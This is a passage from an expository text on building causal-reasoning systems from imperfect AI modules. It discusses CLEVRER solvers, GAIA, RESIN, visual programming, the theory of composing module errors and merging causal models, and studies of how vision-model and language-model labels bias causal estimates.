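Aloe did this with only the correct answers as labels, and no labelled objects or programs. So good answers on CLEVRER do not require a hand-made division into perception, physics and logic, even for counterfactual questions, which had seemed the strongest case for it. Aloe's design does seem to require dividing the scene into objects. When Ding and colleagues replaced the objects with plain image regions, the counterfactual score fell below NS-DR's.

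The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of modules than the scores suggest. Ding and colleagues pretrained Aloe's segmentation network on a separate task, which makes it a module in the ordinary sense. Aloe also differs from NS-DR in its training data, training tasks and architecture, and no experiment varied only the number of modules. The only intervention the questions cover is removing an object, so the score of 75.6% does not measure performance on questions about adding an object or making one heavier.

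Aloe was easier than NS-DR to apply to new problems. Ding and colleagues used it without redesign on CATER, a test of tracking hidden objects. Using NS-DR there would require rewriting its executor and changing its parser's output. They also tested Aloe on ACRE, in which some objects make a machine light up. If an object appeared only beside others that could have lit the machine by themselves, the right answer is "undetermined", however often the machine lit up. On a version whose examples differed from training in how many machines were lit, Aloe got 94.5% of these cases right and a modular system got 16.1%. The modular system did better on questions that required combining information from several pictures, scoring 88.4% to Aloe's 71.2%.

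NS-DR keeps a record that people can read. If it answers wrongly, an engineer can look up the predicted collision that caused the mistake, whereas Aloe's attention weights give only hints. Designers of driving systems face a similar choice. Researchers have also tested both solvers on easy input; Ding and colleagues used only synthetic scenes for Aloe.

### How GAIA matches a word to a detected object

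In the news, a description seldom fits exactly one object in the accompanying image. An article may mention "troops", for example, beside a photograph of six people. *GAIA* (Li, Zareian and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that takes articles in English, Russian and Ukrainian, with their images and video frames, and builds one searchable store of entities, relations and events. A text branch and an image branch first build separate stores. Both use the same list of 187 entity types, 61 relation types and 144 event types, so the results can be merged without translating labels between them.

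To match "troops", GAIA turns the word and its sentence into a vector and compares it with vectors for regions of nearby images. The comparison gives each image a relevance score and a heat map showing which regions fit best. If the score is high enough, GAIA draws a box around the hottest region and links the word to the detected object that overlaps the box most. If no detected object overlaps the box, GAIA adds the box as a new object. GAIA also matches people by identity. When the face recogniser identifies somebody in a photograph and the text branch links a name to the same entry in an outside database, GAIA treats the face and the name as the same person.

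The match can produce information that neither branch produced alone. In the paper's example, the text does not specify the troops' nationality. A flag recogniser finds a Ukrainian flag in the photograph, and a rule assigns Ukrainian nationality to people in the scene. Once GAIA links the word "troops" to those people, it can infer that the troops are Ukrainian. This is a small case of *emergent behaviour*, meaning behaviour of the assembled system that no module shows when tested alone. The same steps would give the wrong nationality to soldiers posing with a captured flag, and Li and colleagues say that the deduction is not certain.

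GAIA as a whole scored well below its individual components. The face recogniser scored 99.6%, the extraction of names and other mentions 91.8%, and the matching of words to image regions 69.2%. In an evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, the full system had to search 1,999 documents, with their images and videos, for information such as the victims of violent deaths. GAIA came first, but only 47.2% of its answers were right, and it found only 21.6% of what it should have found.

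Such a query succeeds only if GAIA finds the event, gives it the right type, finds the victim and recognises the same person elsewhere. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed together 41% of the time. The exact loss at each step is unknown because the module scores come from other datasets. The matching score, for instance, comes from photographs with captions written to describe them, whereas news articles rarely describe their photographs. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the scores which module to repair first.

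### How RESIN fits events to a schema

*RESIN* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a later system from several of the same researchers, uses *schemas* to add expectations about how events unfold. *RESIN-EDITOR* (2023), a paper on a tool for correcting the results by hand, defines schemas as prototypical descriptions of how a type of complex event usually progresses. A schema for a car bombing might include the attack, an arrest, a charge, a trial and a sentence, in that order. Software drafted the schemas from Wikipedia articles, and people then edited them.

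RESIN first extracts events from text, transcribed speech, images and video. It treats video as a series of still images, one per second, so it has little information about motion. It counts an event in a frame and an event in a sentence as the same event if the event types match, the participants' types do not contradict each other, and a trained network rates the frame and sentence as similar. Trained language models then estimate which of two events came earlier.

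Once the events are in order, RESIN looks for the schema that shares the longest sequence with them. Suppose the schema is attack, arrest, charge, trial, sentence, and the system has extracted attack, arrest, trial, charge, sentence. The longest shared sequence has four events, because the charge and trial are swapped and one of them must be left out. The shared events need not be adjacent, so an extra broadcast between the attack and the arrest would not shorten the match. RESIN keeps several candidate matches and ranks them by how well the people, places and relations fit, as well as the events. It then merges the best schema with the extracted events.

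On a collection covering 11 complex events, RESIN filled 958 of 1,738 schema steps, or 55%. This figure measures coverage, not accuracy, for which Wen and colleagues offer examples. The schemas also influence the evidence that RESIN later matches to them. RESIN uses frequent orderings from the schema library to order events, and it merges two reported bombings that share several details because a bombing schema typically has only one. After a double attack, this merging could remove the second bombing from the record and so improve the match.

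*RESIN-11* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 11 kinds of news scenario. It also uses the schemas to predict events. For example, if it found an arrest and a charge, it could predict a trial.

### Order in time and cause

An arrow from one event to another in a RESIN schema means that the first happens before the second, not necessarily that it causes it. After a bombing, for example, hospitals treat the injured, and months later a court tries the suspect. A report of treatment is evidence that a trial will follow, because the bombing leads to both, but closing the hospitals would not prevent the trial. The bombing is a common cause, like the ice in the road-salt example. A schema is therefore useful for predicting events but not for working out the effect of an intervention.

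CLEVRER's explanatory and counterfactual questions use different ideas of causation. In explanatory questions, one event counts as a cause of another if it comes immediately before it on the same object. If a sphere brushes a cube that is already sliding towards a cylinder, the brush counts as a cause of the cube hitting the cylinder, even if the cube would have hit it anyway. A counterfactual question about the same scene depends on a rerun without the sphere, which could show that the sphere made no difference. Aloe's 96.0% on explanatory questions therefore measures agreement with a rule about order and contact, while its 75.6% on counterfactual questions measures how well it predicts the effects of an intervention.

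A video-generating model that detects the direction of time relatively well may still do poorly on causal understanding. *YoCausal* (2026) tests 13 such models, first on the direction of time and then on causal understanding. Several beat chance on the first test, though they remained far below people. LTX-Video and Hunyuan-Video ranked high on that test but scored poorly on the causal one.

### Programs that call vision modules

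NS-DR's question parser could handle only the vocabulary of CLEVRER and needed 1,000 example programs. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) replaced such a parser with GPT-3, a general language model. Its system, VisProg, shows GPT-3 a few instructions with matching programs, and GPT-3 then writes a program for a new instruction. For "Is the truck on the bridge red?", the program might call a detector to locate the truck, crop the image to that area and pass the crop to a second network that answers simple questions about images. VisProg then runs the program and displays the result of each step.

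This method needs no task-specific training. Gupta and Kembhavi used it to answer questions about images, compare pairs of images, label objects using outside knowledge, and edit images. ViperGPT, from 2023, works similarly but has the language model write ordinary Python code. Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, although many current systems in which a language model calls tools use the same approach.

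A correct program can still give a wrong answer. GPT-3 writes the program before any module has processed the image, so if the detector picks out the wrong truck, the remaining steps report that truck's colour. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) addresses this problem by training the vision modules inside the programs, starting with programs that use one vision step and working up to four. This training gives up some of the convenience of using ready-made modules. VisProg also lacks a dynamics predictor like NS-DR's, so it can report where the truck is but has no module to compute what would happen without it.

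### Causal questions about real video

Multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 generally do all this inside one network, built like the vision-language models described earlier but with video frames in place of a single image. The network need not produce a list of detected objects, a predicted path or a causal graph. The model can write out its reasoning, but this text comes from the same network, not from a separate module that somebody could test.

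Engineers can still use such a model as one module among others. *AVA* (2025) describes a system for long videos in which a small vision-language model lists the entities and relations in each event, and a database stores them as a graph. The model may call the same animal "raccoon" in one event and "procyon lotor" in another, so the system compares the names as vectors to find duplicates. This handles synonyms, but comparing names cannot establish whether two mentions of a raccoon refer to the same animal. The system keeps the video frames linked to the events, as INDRA does with its source sentences, so a later step can go back to the frames.

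CausalVQA, published by Foss and colleagues in 2025, is an early benchmark for causal questions about real scenes. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes its five types of question: descriptive, counterfactual, hypothetical, anticipation (what comes next) and planning. The best models of the time scored substantially below people, above all on anticipation and hypothetical questions. NS-DR had similar trouble with motion beyond the recorded video. According to *DMC-CF* (2026), which presents a newer test of counterfactual questions, CausalVQA has 779 videos and about 800 question pairs. If the pairs are spread evenly across the five types, each type has about 160, and a score near 50% on one type is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Small differences between models on a single type are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

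Newer tests are designed to show why models fail. *CaST-Bench* (2026) requires a model to give the chain of events that leads to its answer, with the place and time of each event in the video. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did better than the open models in every category. All models did better when they wrote out such a chain before answering than when they answered directly. Supplying the correct chain raised accuracy by about another 20 to 25 points for both open and proprietary models.

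*CaST-Bench* concludes that understanding causal chains is a main bottleneck, but the gain from supplying a correct chain could also have a simpler explanation. A correct chain contains both the relevant events and the links between them, so it would help a model that had overlooked an event as well as one that had seen every event but linked them wrongly. Testers could separate these cases by supplying the correct events in random order, without the links, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

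*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to checking the links. It has more than 3,000 questions about videos and images, each with a causal graph drawn by experts. It marks the model's answer and also compares its written reasoning with the graph. It reports that leading vision-language models still often give plausible but wrong answers. Training models on explanations that follow the graphs improved both their answers and their reasoning. This work uses explicit causal models to train and test the system rather than as part of the running system, and people still have to draw them by hand.

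## What theory says about combining imperfect modules

Engineers who assemble a system usually know how accurate each module is on its own tests and want to work out how accurate the whole will be. The simplest method is to multiply the success rates, as in the estimate for GAIA's four steps. If a text module, a video module and a causal module are each right in 90% of cases, the estimate for the whole system is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%.

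This figure assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one module's failure on a case doesn't change how likely the others are to fail on it. Real errors often occur together. Fog, for example, may spoil the camera footage and also lead reporters to describe the traffic more vaguely. Errors can also coincide less often than they would if they were independent, for example if one module does badly by day and another by night.

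If three modules each fail on ten out of 100 cases, the share of cases in which all three are right can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if no two modules fail on the same case, because the errors then affect 30 cases. It is 90% if all three fail on the same ten.

| How the errors fall | All three modules right | At least one module right |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 70% | 100% |
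| Independently | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Always on the same cases | 90% | 90% |

A pipeline usually needs every module to be right, so shared errors do less damage than scattered ones. Shared errors are more harmful when modules do the same task and check one another, as INDRA's readers do. The last column gives the most that such checking could achieve, and shared errors lower it.

If modules have error rates e₁, …, eₙ, the share of cases in which all of them are right is at least 1 − (e₁ + … + eₙ) and at most 1 minus the largest error rate. Four steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed in between 20% and 80% of cases, so the 41% estimate for GAIA could be much too high or much too low.

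### What an average success rate leaves out

An average success rate does not show which cases fail. The detector in the bridge example found 91.5% of trucks overall but only 60% at night, and that difference was enough to bias the estimated treatment effect.

An average also does not show what a later module does with an earlier error. Suppose the earlier module is right in a share a of cases. Let g be the later module's success rate when its input is right, and h its success rate when its input is wrong. The final output is then right in a share

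ag + (1 − a)h

of cases. With a and g both at 90%, the system is right 81% of the time if the later module never recovers from a wrong input (h = 0), and 87% if it recovers in 60% of cases. A language model might recover by ignoring a detected object that makes no sense in the scene. Testers who give the later module hand-corrected input measure only g and learn nothing about h.

The same formula shows how improving the earlier module can make the whole system worse. Correcting some of its errors helps only if the later module does better on the corrected inputs than on the faulty ones. A later module trained on faulty inputs, such as NS-DR's dynamics predictor, may do worse on corrected ones.

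### Why software parts compose and learned models may not

Programmers have long built large systems from small parts without multiplying the parts' success rates. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, explain that they can do this because modules have specifications. A *specification* determines, for any input, whether a module's output is correct. Their example is a program that computes taxes. One module calculates the income that counts for tax, another calculates the deductions, which partly depend on that income, and a third writes the tax return.

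If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income module, since the deductions module returned the correct deductions for the number it received. A programmer can also reason about the whole program from the specifications alone. If the income module always returns the correct income, and the deductions module returns the correct deductions for any income, then the deductions will be correct for every taxpayer.

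Kästner and colleagues add that repairing a module should never make such a system less correct, although it may expose faults elsewhere. However, two faults can cancel out. Suppose the income module returns 51,000 instead of 50,000, and the deductions module subtracts 1,000 too much. The taxable income is still correct, and repairing only the income module makes it wrong. Ordinary software can therefore have non-monotonic errors too. But here the specification shows that the remaining fault is in the deductions module, and the tax return is right once every module meets its specification.

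They contrast this with an image-captioning system. A detector chooses words from a list of 1,000 and gives each a confidence score. A language model writes 500 sentences from those words without access to the image, and a ranker compares the sentences with the image and picks one. For a photograph of a "diaper cake", a baby-shower gift made of nappies, the system chose "A blender sitting on top of a cake".

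Any of the three modules could be at fault. The detector listed a blender that was not there, but with a low score. The language model wrote an odd sentence, but it had received an odd word and ranked the sentence only 108th of 500. The ranker picked the sentence despite the low score for "blender", but none of its top-scoring sentences was much good. To assign the fault, we would have to define how low a score must be before later modules drop the word, and how far the ranker should make up for bad sentences.

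Writing such a definition is hard because people disagree about what makes a caption good, and because developers use machine learning when they cannot write the rules down. Even when the right answer is usually clear, such as whether a photograph contains a blender, nobody expects a detector to be right on every image. Developers therefore judge a learned model by its average fit to a set of examples, and Kästner and colleagues write that such measures "do not compose nicely". A score of 95% on test images does not carry over to the images, words or sentences that another module will supply.

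### Conflicts between working features

Specifications do not prevent every conflict. The classic example of feature interaction comes from telephone networks. Call waiting alerts a person on the phone to a new call, while call forwarding sends that call to another number. Each works by itself, but if a subscriber has both and the line is busy, both respond to the same call. Neither specification covers this case, because the teams that wrote them worked separately.

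Kästner and colleagues give a similar example from blogging software. One plug-in replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plug-in runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a smiley, and the weather plug-in no longer recognises the tag. Anyone who knew about both plug-ins could have foreseen this, but 20 plug-ins form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so developers cannot consider them all in advance.

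Components can also affect each other through their physical surroundings. A heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window may each work as specified while the fan blows the heated air out of the window. To predict the room's temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house and how air moves through it, as well as what each controller does.

Kästner and colleagues are less gloomy than these examples suggest. They conclude that learned modules worsen an old problem but do not create a new one. Most real specifications are informal, incomplete or unwritten, and engineers have long managed anyway. They divide systems into parts because nobody can keep a large system in mind, and most of these imperfect divisions work. They then test the assembled system, inspect pairs of parts for conflicts, isolate parts where possible and set rules for resolving conflicts.

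This is a good reply to the claim that modules without specifications cannot form a useful system. It does not restore the ability to predict the behaviour of the whole system from its modules, since the recommended methods mostly involve examining the modules together. Kästner and colleagues also point out that people in a dispute over ordinary software can usually work out a specification afterwards, whereas they may never manage to specify a good caption.

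### Findings that agree in pairs but not together

Checking modules in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three. Suppose a harbour has a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry, each either open or closed. According to one module, the bridge and the tunnel are always in opposite states. According to a second, so are the tunnel and the ferry, and according to a third, so are the bridge and the ferry. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because at least two of the crossings must be in the same state.

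Each report is plausible by itself, and so is any pair of them. But if the bridge is open, the tunnel must be closed and the ferry must be open. The bridge and the ferry are then in the same state, which the reports rule out. Starting with a closed bridge leads to the same contradiction, so no joint model of the three crossings fits all the reports.

Less extreme reports can also contradict each other. With three crossings and only two possible states, at least two crossings are always in the same state, so at most two of the three pairs can be opposite at any moment. The three percentages can therefore add up to at most 200%. If each module reports that its pair is opposite 90% of the time, the total is 270%, so the reports cannot all be true of the same days. They could still all be accurate if the modules used data from different months, and testing each module against its own data would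 then reveal no errors.

*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal problem in statistics as the question of whether any joint distribution fits a given set of distributions over overlapping variables, and whether only one does. The test is stricter for causal models, because their predictions about interventions must also agree.

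### When two causal models can merge

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, work out such a test for a policymaker who receives a different causal model from each of several experts. Suppose one expert draws rain → accidents and another draws rain → wet road → accidents. The experts may simply be describing the same process in different detail. To check this for the variable "accidents", the policymaker asks whether the longer model meets three conditions:

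- The nearest causes of accidents that both models include are exactly the direct causes in the shorter model. Here that is rain.
- Every outside influence on accidents in the longer model passes through those causes. This fails if a burst pipe can also wet the road.
- If somebody sets the shared variables to any values, both models give the same result for accidents.

Two models are *compatible* if, for each shared variable, one of them passes this test. The merged model takes the equation for each shared variable from the more detailed model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model contains no causal loops and preserves every conclusion that either expert could draw about their own variables. It also covers interventions that neither expert could analyse alone, such as changing one variable from each model at once. A weaker version of the test lets the policymaker fix omitted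 influences at default values, for example by assuming that the pipes are intact.

INDRA's conflict over BRAF and MITF fails the third condition unless the models use separate variables for the two forms of BRAF.

With three or more models, the policymaker must check each model against the merger of all the others, as well as checking every pair. The reason is much the same as with the three harbour reports, which conflict only when taken together.

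In one of the paper's examples, two experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields and that poor yields lead to famine, but they disagree about how political conflict causes famine. One believes it does so only by reducing yields, while the other believes it does so directly. Neither model contains the other, so the policymaker cannot merge them. Bradley, Dietrich and List had earlier proved that no rule for merging causal graphs can satisfy a particular set of requirements that seem reasonable. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this result partly by merging only compatible models, and they reject one of the requirements as unreasonable.

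The method uses probabilities to combine incompatible models. Suppose a third expert accepts the direct-effect model but adds that corruption causes conflict, which makes those two models compatible. The policymaker's confidence is 0.4 in the indirect-effect expert, 0.6 in the original direct-effect expert and 0.5 in the third expert. If the experts are right or wrong independently, the chance that only the first is right is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08. The chance that the first is wrong and at least one of the others is right is 0.48. The remaining combinations are excluded, either because incompatible models cannot both be right or because the method rules out the case where no expert is right. The direct effect therefore has a probability of 0.48 ÷ (0.08 + 0.48), or about 86%.

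This method makes two assumptions that are doubtful for AI modules. It assumes that experts are right or wrong independently of one another, but modules that learned from the same papers may share their mistakes, as INDRA's readers did. It also assumes that experts who use the same variable name mean the same thing, and Alrajeh and colleagues state that their approach does not cover cases where the meanings differ. An assembled system must therefore establish what each module's variables refer to before it applies the test, so that "trucks" does not mean trucks that crossed in one model and trucks detected in another.

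### What two separate studies can show together

Combined models can sometimes answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Gresele and colleagues consider an effect with two independent causes. One study measured the effect and the first cause, another measured the effect and the second cause, and no study measured all three variables in the same people.

The worked example is abstract, but a medical version would be a trial in which 50% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may decide the outcome for everyone, with half of the patients recovering only if they take it and the other half only if they do not. No trial of this kind can distinguish these possibilities, because no patient can both take the treatment and not take it.

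Now suppose another study finds that only people with a certain gene recover, and that 60% of patients have it. Of every 100 patients, the 40 without the gene will not recover with or without the treatment. Of the 60 with the gene, 50 recover with the treatment and 50 recover without it, so ten fail to recover in each case. The treatment affects the outcome only for patients who fail to recover in exactly one of the two cases, so it matters for at most 20 people. The second study did not include the treatment, but it lowers the maximum share of patients for whom the treatment matters from 100% to 20%.

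The two studies together still do not show that the treatment affects anyone. Gresele and colleagues prove that, in their basic setting, if the studies are consistent with each other, the new information can rule out strong individual effects but never the weakest effect that the original study allows.

Their basic setting also requires a known causal graph, variables with only two values, two independent causes, and no hidden factor that affects more than one variable. They outline how to relax most of these conditions, but the calculations grow quickly. An effect with two yes/no causes can respond to them in 16 ways, and one with five causes in more than four billion. In simulations with 1,000 random sets of probabilities, combining the studies ruled out some possible models at least 30% of the time. Sometimes it ruled out more than half, but often few or none.

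### How approximation errors add up

Engineers often simplify a causal model in stages and compare each version with the one before. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the final version can be far from the original even if each step introduces only a small error.

In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the next removes the influence of the other. The error of a simplification is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions when somebody sets both machines to their highest value. This common measure is large when one model gives very little probability to outcomes that are likely under the other. The two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, which add up to 0.61, but the error between the original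 and the final model is 1.52.

The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature will be above its lowest value. In the final model, the chance is about 1% (the paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%). Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large, however small the error allowed at each step.

They solve this by measuring error differently, which guarantees that two successive steps with errors e and e′ have a total error of at most e + e′. In the air-conditioner example, the steps now have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, below the limit of 0.42. A related paper, *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), defines the overall error as the largest error across the interventions considered, so good predictions for common interventions cannot hide a bad one for a rare intervention.

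The guarantee concerns only the distance from a reference model, which may itself be wrong about the world. It covers successive simplifications of one causal model, not an assembled pipeline in which a detector's mistakes enter a causal estimate. The modeller also has to define what each intervention means in practice. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, a diet can change total cholesterol by changing either of two kinds of lipoprotein, so a model that includes only the total may be accurate for some diets and not for others. "Closing a bridge" is similarly vague if a report does not give the hours.

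### Finding causal variables in images

All these results start with named variables, such as rainfall or treatment. A camera supplies only pixels, which the system has to turn into variables before it can model what causes what. NS-DR's developers solved this by labelling objects in thousands of frames. *Causal representation learning* tries to find the variables without such labels.

Many sets of variables can describe the same images. Suppose an image depends only on the brightness of a red lamp, R, and a blue lamp, B. A network could store R and B, or it could store their sum and difference, since either pair is enough to reconstruct the image. But an intervention such as switching off the red lamp changes only R in the first pair, while it changes both variables in the second. Images alone may not be enough to tell which pair matches the real controls, so researchers have to add assumptions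 or other data. Some methods use images from before and after interventions on each variable. Others use several kinds of measurement of the same scene, or sequences over time.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested one method of each kind on a physical device with known controls. The device is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, two rotating polarising filters and several light sensors. Its five controls are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A successful method should recover the values of these controls from the images and sensor readings. None of the three did so consistently.

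Gamella and colleagues gave the method that uses interventions 60,000 images and scored it by how strongly its variables correlated with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. It scored 0.285 on real images, and five runs with different random starting values produced very different causal graphs. On images from a simulator without random noise, it scored 0.891. The simulated images look much like the real ones, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. Most of the methods failed even on the simulated data.

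The method that combines several kinds of measurement could not separate the angles of the two filters, even when one of its inputs included a sensor reading that matched one of the angles almost perfectly.

The images did contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary network with the correct colours and angles as labels, and it reliably recovered these values from new images. This is a reason for system builders to label the important variables where possible, rather than expect a method to discover them.

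In this test, Gamella and colleagues chose the control values themselves, so the causal relations among the five variables were artificial. The test therefore covers assumptions about how variables produce images, but not about how real variables affect one another. A method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on street footage, but one that passed could still fail there.

### Whether working systems meet the conditions

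A theorem establishes what follows from its conditions, but not how often those conditions hold in practice. Alrajeh and colleagues report that models from real cases often fail their strictest test, and that more of them pass the weaker versions. But they chose these cases to illustrate the method, so the results don't show how common such failures are. The 30% that Gresele and colleagues report comes from simulations with random probabilities, not from pairs of real studies. Rischel and Weichwald built their air-conditioner model to show how large the discrepancy can be, so it isn't evidence of the typical size.

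Finding out requires measurements on an assembled system. For the reliability calculation, evaluators would have to check every module's output on the same cases, using the inputs each module actually received. With 900 randomly chosen cases, they could estimate the share in which all three modules were right to within about three percentage points, and see which errors occurred together. For causal models, they would have to check that shared names mean the same thing, then count how many of the models a system extracts from text pass the compatibility test. Either figure would apply only to the system and kind of input examined, and evaluators would have to measure again after replacing a module.

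## Experiments that feed recognised text and video into causal estimates

Several research groups have made such measurements at one connection, where a recognition module's output becomes the data for a causal estimate. In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) filmed a randomised experiment on garden ants and had people label all the footage, so that they could compare the effect calculated from people's labels with the effect calculated from a vision model's labels.

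### The ant experiment

Ants pluck particles off each other's bodies, which helps stop infections spreading through the colony. The biologists on the team wanted to know whether one type of particle prompts more of this grooming than another. They put three worker ants in a small container, applied one of two particle types, chosen at random, to one ant, and filmed the other two. One groomer carried a dot of blue paint and the other orange, so observers could tell them apart. After discarding a video in which an ant's leg had stuck to the paint, the team had 44 ten-minute videos, 24 with one particle type and 20 with the other.

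Three observers, who did not know which particle each group had received, marked the start and end of every grooming episode. Because particle types were assigned at random, the difference in average grooming between the two sets of videos estimates the effect of particle type on grooming. Cadei and colleagues treated the estimate from these labels as the correct answer, although it would have been somewhat different with another 44 groups of ants. They then tested how closely a vision model trained on labels for only some of the videos could match that estimate.

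Each model used a ready-made vision encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, and a small network that turned the encoder's output for a frame into a probability of grooming. They combined six encoders with six ways of choosing the labelled frames, and varied the small network's size, training settings and random starting values. This gave 6,480 models, which they ran on two frames per second of video, or 52,800 frames.

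### How a small error rate can cause a large bias

Let T be the treatment (0 or 1 for the two particle types), X a video frame, Y the true outcome (1 if the frame shows grooming, otherwise 0) and f(X) the model's prediction. Cadei and colleagues define the treatment effect bias as

TEB = (E[f(X) | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 1)]) − (E[f(X) | do(T = 0)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]).

Each bracket is the average amount by which the model overstates grooming under one treatment. As with the truck detector, these errors cancel only if they are equal under both treatments. If the model overstates grooming by three percentage points under one treatment and understates it by three under the other, the estimate is off by six points.

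The bias can be much larger than the error rate. Cadei and colleagues prove that a model that misclassifies a share e of frames can bias the estimated effect by up to e divided by the smaller group's share of frames. If a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 frames, an error rate of 5%, the bias is largest when all 50 errors are in the smaller group and go in the same direction, for example when the model labels frames as grooming when they show none.

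| Frames in the smaller group | Largest share of that group misclassified | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 50 of 500 | 0.10 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |

A bias of 0.50 means that the estimated difference in grooming is wrong by 50 percentage points, which makes the estimate useless. A model with 95% accuracy can have a bias this large, or no bias if its errors balance. The proof assumes that the model gives yes/no answers. It describes the worst case, so it does not show how large the bias usually is.

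### Why rounding probabilities adds bias

Many programs convert a model's probabilities to yes/no answers by default, usually by rounding at 0.5. Suppose a model gives each of 100 frames from one group a 0.6 probability of showing grooming, and each of 100 frames from the other group a 0.4 probability. If these probabilities are right, about 60 and 40 of the frames show grooming, a difference of 20 points. Rounding changes the counts to 100 and 0, a difference of 100 points. Rounding can also hide an effect. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, every frame rounds to "no grooming" and the real difference of 30 points disappears.

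More data does not solve this. Cadei and colleagues prove that even if a model learns the true probabilities, rounding them generally gives the wrong average for each group. Only one threshold would give the right average, and finding it requires information that the researcher does not have. In their simulated example, the true effect is about 0.22, but the estimate from rounded predictions stays near 0.26 however large the sample. They recommend averaging the probabilities without rounding them and, when human observers disagree about a frame, keeping the share who saw grooming instead of the majority's answer.

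In the ant experiment, rounding the predictions increased the average size of the bias. The reported p-value of about 10⁻²⁵ overstates the strength of the evidence, because the models all used the same 44 videos and many shared an encoder. The researchers also weighted the training so that frames with and without grooming counted equally in total. Unless the two kinds of frame are equally common, this weighting shifts the predicted probabilities away from the true ones, so the unrounded predictions could be biased too.

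They repeated the test on coloured images of handwritten digits, for which they had set the true effect. Across 400 networks, rounding made no statistically significant difference. Digits are easy to recognise, so most probabilities were likely close to 0 or 1 before rounding.

### What changed the estimated effect

The choice of videos to label mattered most when there were few labels. Cadei and colleagues compared labelling nine videos spread over the whole experiment, nine from a single batch, and five from the same position under the camera. Biases were closest to zero with the spread-out videos, but even then the average bias of the 200 most accurate models differed significantly from zero. The advantage of spreading out the labels was less obvious when most of the videos had them.

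Labelling one batch at a time is convenient, but a model trained on a single batch may learn details peculiar to it. This may also explain why one encoder, MAE, did much worse than the others. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and most of an ant video is background, so Cadei and colleagues suspect that it represented the background in more detail than the ants. In support of this, its vectors for labelled and unlabelled frames differed most when the labels came from a single camera position.

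Among the other five encoders, better classification did not narrow the range of biases. Some models with a balanced accuracy above 95% (the average of their accuracy on frames with and without grooming) still estimated an effect up to 50% larger or smaller than the one human observers would find. A biologist who picked a model for its accuracy could therefore misreport the effect by that much.

A better rule is to estimate the bias itself on a small labelled set. The researchers took 1,000 random frames from the videos not used for training, calculated each model's bias on them, and checked how well this predicted its bias on the whole experiment. The rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Balanced accuracy on the same frames was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.42 (more accurate models tended to have less bias). With labels from a single batch, the model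 with the smallest bias on the 1,000 frames understated the effect by 11%, and the most accurate one by 18%.

All these results come from one experiment and a few encoders, so the percentages may not hold for other footage. The experiment was also randomised and run under controlled lighting. With street cameras and observational data, errors could differ between the groups for more reasons.

### Conclusions drawn from language-model labels

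Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to label texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such labels lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 existing datasets. One task, for example, was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models do each task with five to seven prompts, which produced 13 million labels.

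For each task they wrote hypotheses that a researcher might test, 2,361 in all. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis twice with the same regression, once on the human labels and once on a language model's, and counted the language model's result as wrong in three cases:

- It showed a significant difference where the human labels did not.
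- It missed a significant difference that the human labels showed.
- It showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

The overall risk, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, was 31% for the largest models (70 billion parameters or more) and 50% for small ones (about one billion). Guessing "no difference" half the time and each direction a quarter of the time would give a risk of 62.5%. Missed differences were more common than false ones. Even when a language model's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, its estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

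The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. As with the ants, accuracy predicted the risk poorly. In an analysis of what predicted the errors, differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the explained variation, the models' labelling performance for 8%, and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. A confidence score for each label, like INDRA's belief score for each statement, would not reveal the problem either, because the bias depends on how the errors differ between the groups.

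Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the language model's labels give 0.051, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates are nearly the same. Error rates approached 70% for p-values near the 0.05 threshold. A real project with unclear texts could have higher error rates, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are now old, and newer ones may have lower error rates.

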